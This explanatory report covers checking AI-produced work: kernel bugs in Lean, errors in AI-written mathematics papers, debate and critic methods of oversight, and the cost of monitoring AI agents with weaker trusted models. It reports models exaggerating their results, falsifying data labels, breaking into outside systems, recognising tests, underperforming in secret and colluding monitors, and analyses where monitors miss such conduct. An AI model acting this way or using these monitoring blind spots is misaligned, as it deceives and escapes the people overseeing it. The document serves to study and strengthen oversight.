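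Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted the 76,000-line version, a rewritten proof of the same theorems, on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran six kernels on it, and all six had accepted it within five hours. This took longer than Sutherland's runs on the full proof, probably because Lean's own kernel uses only one thread.

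Understanding the proof takes much longer. Rubinstein, a number theorist, is also writing a guide to it for human readers, with help from three AI models. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. For some purposes, a developer checking a model's work would likewise need to know only that the work is correct.

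### Bugs in the kernel

An AI model that can find flaws in other software can also find them in a kernel. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, because of a bug in its kernel. An out-of-date copy of nanoda also accepted it, because of a different bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

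*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues against relying on second checkers because Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. But when an OpenAI researcher later used an AI model to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda, a second checker, caught every one he found. To be accepted, a false proof has to exploit a flaw in each kernel that checks it, and running another kernel costs a dollar or two.

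Lean's developers responded by distributing more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language with a different compiler. This work only has to be done once for everyone who uses Lean.

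An untrusted proof can also compromise the machine that checks it, because Lean files may contain code that runs during compilation. The people who checked the Riemann proof therefore ran their kernels on an exported copy that contained only the logical steps.

### Reading the statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement to check that it means what its author or readers think it means.

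Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

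The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It is one line long and was already in *Mathlib*, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

Other theorems need far more reading. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. At a minute per line (an invented rate), a mathematician would need about 93 hours to read them, which would cost about $7,000 at $75 an hour. The human cost of checking thus depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof.

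The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. It treats the proof as the best evidence that they are right, since a mistake in a definition would usually make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. That is reasonable if mistakes are accidental, but a proof is much weaker evidence when a deceptive system writes both it and the definitions, because the system could choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove. A developer who wants proofs from an untrusted model should have someone else write the statement.

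### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems in mathematics. About 45% of them came with some Lean code.

The manuscripts were cheap to produce. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. But the model failed on more than 90% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If the failures took as much computing as the successes, the total cost per problem with a result was about $1,100 to $11,000.

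Checking a manuscript without Lean code costs about as much as producing the results. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a specialist paid $75 an hour needs a 40-hour week to check one manuscript, which comes to $3,000. With about two manuscripts per problem, checking costs nearly $6,000 per problem, in the middle of the range for producing the results. Checking all of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code would cost $1.2 million, and few people are qualified to do it.

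Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of the three had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the share with undiscovered errors was unknown.

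Lean code accompanying a manuscript doesn't guarantee that a kernel has checked the main result. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same manuscript. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

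The written argument can also differ from the one the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an OpenAI model a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone told that Lean had verified the proof would have trusted the incorrect written argument.

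The team found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one lemma, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written explanation needs its own review. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

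There is also a proof that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into formal language, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like Cohen's theorem about virus detectors, this result applies to the general case, and a translator could still succeed on most ordinary texts.

AI has made it much easier to ask the producer for a formal proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers. A journal could therefore require Lean code from authors, much as curl's maintainers can require a demonstration with each bug report. Its reviewers could then spend their time on the statement and the explanation.

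### Research without a proof checker

Most research findings can't be formally proved. For example, researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method makes AI models perform better. Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI could do this kind of research, and both had an unusually good way to judge the results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

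Epoch AI could compare each result with the gain from a method people had already found. A company that uses AI to look for something new has no known answer to compare with. It can repeat the experiments, but checking may then take as much computing as the original work, and repeating an experiment won't help if it measured the wrong thing. A weaker model that read only the write-ups would have started from an exaggerated account.

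*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both results. An experiment can fail to support its conclusion without causing a crash that would reveal the problem.

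If two authors each spent two days judging each result, at $75 an hour (both figures are invented), each result would cost $2,400 to judge. Expertise is a bigger difficulty than money. These judges had already worked on the same question, so they had much of the knowledge they needed before the agents started. For a new question, a developer would have to find someone with similar knowledge or pay someone to acquire it. If AI agents produced a hundred such results a week, judging them at that rate would take 3,200 hours, a full week's work for 80 experts.

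One task and two questions are too few to estimate how often AI research is wrong, and newer models may do better. But the studies show that a competent write-up and working code are poor evidence that a result is sound.

### Two models arguing before a judge

Rejecting a piece of work can be much easier than approving it, because one serious flaw is enough to reject it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using this asymmetry to help a weak judge. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's case. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out.

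The debate proposal draws on the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who reads a single written argument can check answers to problems in the class NP, such as finding a proof of limited length. If two perfect debaters take turns, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class. Real debaters are not perfect, so the theorem shows what debate might achieve at best.

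In the paper's very simple experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time with randomly chosen pixels, and 89% of the time when two programs took turns choosing them, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one.

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

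Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, up from 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, up from 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Like the Lean kernel, but on a smaller scale, this check prevents one way of lying, fabricating quotations, however persuasive the debater is.

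The judges in all these story experiments lacked information, and could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story. A trusted monitor may have all the information and still be unable to understand it. Kenton and colleagues tested this difference in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which included mathematics and logic questions as well as stories. Debate again beat a single adviser who might argue for either side. Compared with letting the weak judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the judge could not see the text, but had mixed results on the other tasks.

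A dishonest debater can also make an argument with an error that neither side can locate. Suppose it supports a false claim with 100 plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake, but a judge who examines one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

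Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits a claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true. The debate then continues on a step whose estimate the prover disputes. The estimator now only has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the wrong step. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, as long as the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The 100-step argument above can violate this condition, because small doubts about every step add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

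### Models trained to criticise

A simpler method is to train a model to write critiques for a human judge. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended this to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid people to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, then trained a model on the results. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time.

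The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Using a critic makes flaws easier to find, but a person must still confirm them, which is the step that overwhelmed the curl team. The method also relies on the critic to report the flaws it finds. If the only model good enough to criticise an untrusted model is another copy of it, both copies may conceal the same flaw.

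### How far ahead can the producer be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model trying to get past it, and rated both sides with the *Elo* system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is R₁ and the other model's is R₂, the overseer wins with probability

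**P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))**

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, based on how often users prefer its answers to another model's, and a separate rating for each role in each game. In the experiments, the game rating followed the general one in three stages. It stayed flat while the model was too weak to play, rose in a straight line as the model improved, and levelled off once the model could do no better. The slope of the rise differs between games, so the same gap in general ability can be harmless in one task and decisive in another. If a general gap of 400 points becomes a gap of 100 in the game, the weaker overseer wins 36% of the time, but if it becomes 800, the overseer wins only 1%.

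The team fitted these curves to four games: a debate; the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them; a game in which the stronger model hid a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in a piece of code; and a war game. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the stronger model's general rating is 400 points higher, along with the Elo difference that would produce the same odds in a single contest.

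| Game | Oversight succeeds | Equivalent Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | About even |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 320 points |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% | 380 points |
| War game | 9.4% | 390 points |

These figures allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only if each becomes much easier. Suppose the task favours neither the overseer nor the model it checks, and the total gap in general ability is 400 points. One step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at each step, the success rate is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Making the overseer's task easier therefore raises the success rate more than adding intermediate models does.

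The success rates fall further for larger gaps. If a monitor really caught only 10% of backdoors, it would miss most single attempts by an untrusted model. Over ten attempts, it would still have a 65% chance of catching at least one if its misses were independent. They may not be, since a monitor that cannot understand a trick will probably miss it every time.

These games may not resemble real work. The general rating measures which chat answers users like, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model can hide or find a backdoor. A game also has a clear winner and a deception for the overseer to look for, while an AI agent may do thousands of honest tasks before it attempts anything harmful. Real oversight would then be harder than the games suggest, because the overseer would have to deal with false alarms, which a single success rate does not separate from misses.

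Other differences favour the overseer. A developer can run the code, divide a job among several models or restrict what each can access. For some tasks, it can also require a test or formal proof with each result, so that a simple program does the checking and the gap in ability matters much less.

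## What it costs to monitor AI agents with weaker, trusted models

A developer can require a formal proof or a passing test only when a program can check the result, and much of what AI agents do can't be checked this way. Agents change settings, move data and write ordinary code on a company's machines, and a harmful change can look much like a useful one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have AI models read their agents' work, but neither company appears to have published what this costs per task.

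### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI monitors Astra's work for customers with a system that reads the conversation, the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor looks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as destroying data or sending it somewhere without permission. If it finds something serious, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. A similar system inside the company alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of the customer system as "significant" but gives no figure.

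The monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so the agent doesn't have to wait, but it can do harm before the monitor reacts. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours.

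A monitor also can't catch harmful work it doesn't read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful tasks it reads but reads only 75% of all tasks, it catches 60% of harmful tasks overall. METR's estimate describes the system in July, and by September OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company.

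The gap was much larger in one area of Anthropic's operations, where Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's own risk assessment, notes that Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the work in the area where all these incidents happened. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would miss 499 out of 500 harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

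METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk assessment that deals with models working against the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it did not test the monitors. OpenAI calls monitoring an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on training its models to behave well.

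### Nine and a half cents per task

The companies don't publish their costs, so an invented budget is the best available substitute. The first section's example had a million items, ten of them harmful, and a check that caught eight. Suppose the items are agent tasks that cost $1 each to run. A weak monitor reads every task and flags 5% of them for a strong checker, which passes 0.1% of all tasks on to people. A person spends 20 minutes reviewing each of those, which costs $25 at $75 an hour.

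| Stage | Tasks checked | Price per check | Total | Cost per task run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitor | 1,000,000 | $0.02 | $20,000 | 2 cents |
| Strong checker | 50,000 | $1 | $50,000 | 5 cents |
| People | 1,000 | $25 | $25,000 | 2.5 cents |
| All three | | | $95,000 | 9.5 cents |

Monitoring catches eight of the ten harmful tasks, at about $12,000 each, and adds 9.5% to the cost of running the tasks. To catch eight, the weak monitor has to flag nine of the ten, and the strong checker has to forward eight of those nine. If the strong checker read everything, checking would cost more than running the tasks.

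The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the budget | Cost per task run | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 cents | $11,900 |
| The weak monitor costs 4 cents, not 2 | 11.5 cents | $14,400 |
| The strong checker reads 10% of tasks, not 5% | 14.5 cents | $18,100 |
| People review 1% of tasks, not 0.1% | 32 cents | $40,000 |
| A human review costs $2,400, not $25 | $2.47 | $309,000 |
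| One task in a million is harmful, not ten | 9.5 cents | $119,000 |

The price of the weak monitor affects the total cost least. Even if the monitor were free, the total would fall only to 7.5 cents. The share of tasks that people review has a much larger effect because it can vary widely.

The cost of human review depends on how serious a flag must be before a person checks it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its work on 54,218 coding tasks taken from internal records, and had a monitor grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at level 3 or above, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged another 13.6% at level 1 or 2, often for minor faults such as overstating success. At $25 per flag, human review would cost 1.6 cents per task if people reviewed only the serious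 flags, and $3.42 per task if they reviewed every flag, which is over three times as much as running the task.

A developer that runs a million tasks a day would need about 42 full-time reviewers at a review rate of 0.1%, and about 420 at 1%. The reviewers must also be able to judge the work in 20 minutes. The fifth row of the table uses $2,400 per review, the previous section's estimate for judging one piece of AI research. At that price, human review costs more than everything else combined, even if only one task in a thousand needs it.

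The cost per catch depends just as heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for deliberate sabotage. None of Astra's simulated tasks received a level 4 flag, the grade for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. But even a perfect monitor could find nothing in 54,218 tasks if the true rate were 50 in a million, five times the rate in the budget.

Serious incidents may be much rarer than that. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 481 million records of its models' activity for more break-ins after finding the first ones. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If each review cost 10 cents (an invented price), the second stage would have cost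 $920,000, or $230,000 per incident. Having Claude read all the records would have cost $48 million.

An earlier search of 141,000 records missed one of the four incidents because it left out the relevant records. No model could have found that incident without those records, so a broad, cheap first stage was more useful here than a better model would have been.

When a missed task could do great harm, a developer should worry more about the monitor's recall than about its price. In the original budget, monitoring pays for itself if each catch prevents more than $12,000 of damage on average. If each missed task did $1 million of damage, the two misses would cost $2 for every task run, 21 times as much as the monitoring.

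### When the monitor falls behind

If the models doing the work improve and the monitor stays the same, the monitor's recall will probably fall, as it did in the oversight games in the previous section. There are signs of this in a series of tests where OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, to judge what agents had done. Even with access to everything the agents wrote and did, Sol generally judged the work of its successor, Astra, less accurately than that of another copy of Sol.

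A developer can restore recall by lowering the monitor's threshold, so that it flags tasks that look only slightly suspicious. To estimate the price, suppose that the weak monitor gives each task a suspicion score, and that the scores of honest and harmful tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. Let *d* be the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. To catch 90% of the harmful tasks, the monitor must flag this share of the honest ones:

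**share flagged = Φ(1.28 − d)**

In the original budget, the weak monitor catches 90% of the harmful tasks and flags 5% of the honest ones, so *d* is about 2.9. *d* shrinks as harmful work looks more like honest work. If people still review 2% of what the weak monitor flags, each flagged task costs $1 for the strong checker and an average of 50 cents for human review. Each task run then costs 2 cents plus $1.50 times the share of tasks flagged.

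| Weak monitor's recall at the old threshold | Share it must flag to catch 90% again | Cost per task run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9.5 cents |
| 80% | 11% | 19 cents |
| 60% | 27% | 42 cents |
| 40% | 46% | 70 cents |
| 20% | 68% | $1.05 |

The cost doubles when recall falls by only ten points. In the last row, the strong checker reads two-thirds of the tasks, so the weak monitor saves very little. The table probably overstates the cost of human review somewhat, because the strong checker should dismiss most of the slightly suspicious tasks. But it also assumes that the strong checker doesn't fall behind too.

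Lowering the threshold isn't always worthwhile. When the weak monitor's recall has fallen to 60%, a developer that leaves the threshold alone still spends $95,000 per million tasks and catches about five of the ten harmful ones. Lowering the threshold brings that back up to eight but raises the cost to about $423,000. Each additional catch costs about $123,000, ten times the original cost per catch. A developer worried about leaked customer data might not think that worth paying, but one worried about the theft of its most advanced model should.

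More false alarms also mean more interruptions. If the system pauses every task sent to a person, and each pause costs an honest customer $10 (an invented figure), the pauses add 1 cent per task to the original budget. At a recall of 60%, with the threshold lowered, they would add about 5 cents per task.

### How far the comparison with crime goes

An AI model runs on its developer's machines, where the developer can record everything it does, whereas criminals choose their own tools and work out of sight. A spammer whose message is blocked loses a fraction of a cent and tries again, but if a monitor catches a model committing sabotage, the developer could withdraw every copy of that model. A monitor that catches 80% of sabotage attempts has only a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row, if its misses are independent.

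That protection depends on whether the developer recognises a caught action as sabotage. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to models that are too eager to finish the task or interpret their instructions too loosely. A deliberately harmful action could look the same, and the developer might correct it and keep using the model. Unlike a bank, whose customers report thefts, the developer often has nobody who can tell it what the model intended.

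The developer can look for intentions in the model's written reasoning, an advantage no bank or mail provider has. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), Anthropic's monitors would have caught the METR researcher testing them almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Rein adds that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that in recent incidents they left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system records.

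This advantage is shrinking. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and reveals less about misbehaviour. Astra also needs less written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of competition mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes. The equivalent time for Sol was under four minutes.

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised to hold back larger models if monitoring became too unreliable, but the company has not said how unreliable it would have to be. Such a delay could cost OpenAI far more than the monitoring, because its income depends on better models.

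Monitoring also costs more when an agent's reasoning reveals less. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning detected sabotage much better than those that read only the reasoning, but they had much more to read. If actions and their results made up nine-tenths of a record (an invented share), reading everything would cost ten times as much as reading the reasoning alone. In the original budget, raising the weak monitor's cost from 2 cents to 20 would nearly triple the total. Activation probes, which OpenAI says it is investigating, would be much cheaper.

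Developers can also retrain a model that misbehaves, which mail providers can't do with spammers. But a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. When Anthropic added a classifier to some of the simulated tasks it uses to train its models, it changed the classifier so that training would not encourage evasion. It had paused the riskier tasks for several weeks while it built the classifier, and some remained paused until people could review them. It gave no figure for the cost of the delay.

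It can also be hard to tell whether retraining has worked. Astra did far better than Sol on several tests of behaviour that had caused trouble in earlier incidents. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate one of those incidents, was not encouraged by the improvement because he thought OpenAI might have suppressed particular behaviours without removing the cause. OpenAI replies in effect that it wrote several of the tests after training had finished, so Astra could not have learned to pass them specifically. That is reasonable evidence that the improvement extends beyond the training tasks, but Astra also showed more signs than Sol of recognising when it was being tested.

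Cutting off the accounts that receive the money is one of the most effective measures against spam and scams, but it has no equivalent here because a hostile model has no profits to reduce. Sabotage doesn't require extra resources either, and deliberately doing a job badly may take less computing than doing it well. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. The surest check is to have another model or person, possibly one of equal ability, do the same task, which costs at least another dollar in the budget.

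A bank's losses are fairly predictable because it faces thousands of thieves who use different methods, but ten copies of one model may all use the same trick. Suppose each copy attempts one harmful task and the monitor has 80% recall. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten tasks is about one in ten million. If it catches either all ten or none, that chance is 20%. A budget based on averages would not reflect this difference, because the monitor catches eight tasks on average in both cases.

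If an AI agent uses the same deceptive method repeatedly, detecting it once can help the developer find the other cases. Antivirus companies can protect all their customers by adding a signature for one malware family, and an AI developer can similarly search its old records for other uses of the method. This helps only if the developer kept the records and caught the first case before any irreversible harm.

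A single miss may also cost far more than a fraud or a virus infection. A bank can estimate the cost of the next card fraud from millions of earlier cases, but an AI developer has almost no record of serious sabotage. Suppose one missed task in a thousand led to a loss of $1 billion and the others did no damage. The average loss per miss would be $1 million, but the developer would probably see hundreds of harmless misses first and might conclude that it was spending too much on monitoring.

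A monitor that reacts 15 minutes later is of little use against actions that can't be undone, such as sending secret files outside the company. The developer would need to check those actions before they happen. If an agent took 200 steps and each check took two seconds (both invented figures), checking every step would delay the task by nearly seven minutes. Checking only the five steps that could do permanent damage would delay it by ten seconds, if the developer could identify those steps in advance.

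### A weaker monitor or a less trusted one

The usual proposal is to use a weak, trusted monitor, but OpenAI's monitors have not been especially weak. In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking at the highest reasoning setting, according to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026). This suggests the company was willing to pay for better detection.

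An older model is not necessarily more trustworthy. In the simulation of internal coding work, Sol, the older model, received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also gave both models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI reports that Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Monitoring consists largely of labelling other models' work, so Sol's result is a serious reason not to use it as a monitor unchecked. Apollo cautions that Astra's low rate is weak evidence of its real character, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

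A very weak model probably couldn't keep up a deception across thousands of tasks, but it would also miss more bad behavior as a monitor. The developer has to decide how much recall to give up for a monitor they can trust more.

Suppose a strong monitor catches 95% of harmful tasks if it is honest and none if it is helping the model it watches, while a weak but honest monitor catches 60%. On average, the strong monitor catches more unless the chance that it is dishonest exceeds 37%. But the average isn't the right measure if a single catch would lead the developer to withdraw the model.

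A weak monitor is most useful against varied and repeated attempts. If it had a 60% chance of catching each attempt and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 99.99% of the time. A strong monitor with a 5% chance of being dishonest would catch at least one only about 95% of the time. But if the untrusted model used a single trick that the weak monitor either always or never recognised, the weak monitor's chance would fall to 60%, and the strong monitor would be the better choice.

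A developer could easily underestimate the 5% figure, which should be the probability that the monitor is dishonest if the model it watches is hostile, since otherwise there is no sabotage to hide. For two copies of the same model, that probability could be close to 100%. A model that another company trained separately might be less likely to share the problem, but the developer would have to let it read confidential code.

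A strong monitor also costs more. In the original budget, having a $1 monitor read every task would raise the cost per task from 9.5 cents to about $1.03, if people still reviewed 0.1% of tasks. With 95% recall, it would catch 9.5 harmful tasks per million instead of 8, so each additional catch would cost about $620,000. A company might pay this for the small share of tasks that involve its most sensitive systems and use the cheaper setup for the rest.

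The cheaper arrangement already combines the two kinds of monitor, but it lets the strong checker dismiss alarms. If the checker were dishonest, it could dismiss all nine harmful tasks that the weak monitor flagged, and nobody would see them. To guard against this, the developer could have people review a random 1% of the roughly 49,000 tasks that the checker dismisses. This would cost about $12,000 per million tasks, or 1.2 cents per task. The sample would have only about a 9% chance of including at least one of the nine harmful tasks. Over ten million tasks, the chance of including at least one harmful task would rise to 60%. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as harmful.

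The developer can find out sooner whether the checker is faulty or dishonest by planting known examples of sabotage among the flagged tasks. If an honest checker reports eight out of nine real cases, one that dismissed all 20 planted cases would almost certainly be faulty or dishonest. The 20 checks would cost $20, plus the work of writing convincing examples. A capable checker might recognise the planted cases and behave well only on those. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, so Sol, the weaker model, may be easier to test this way.
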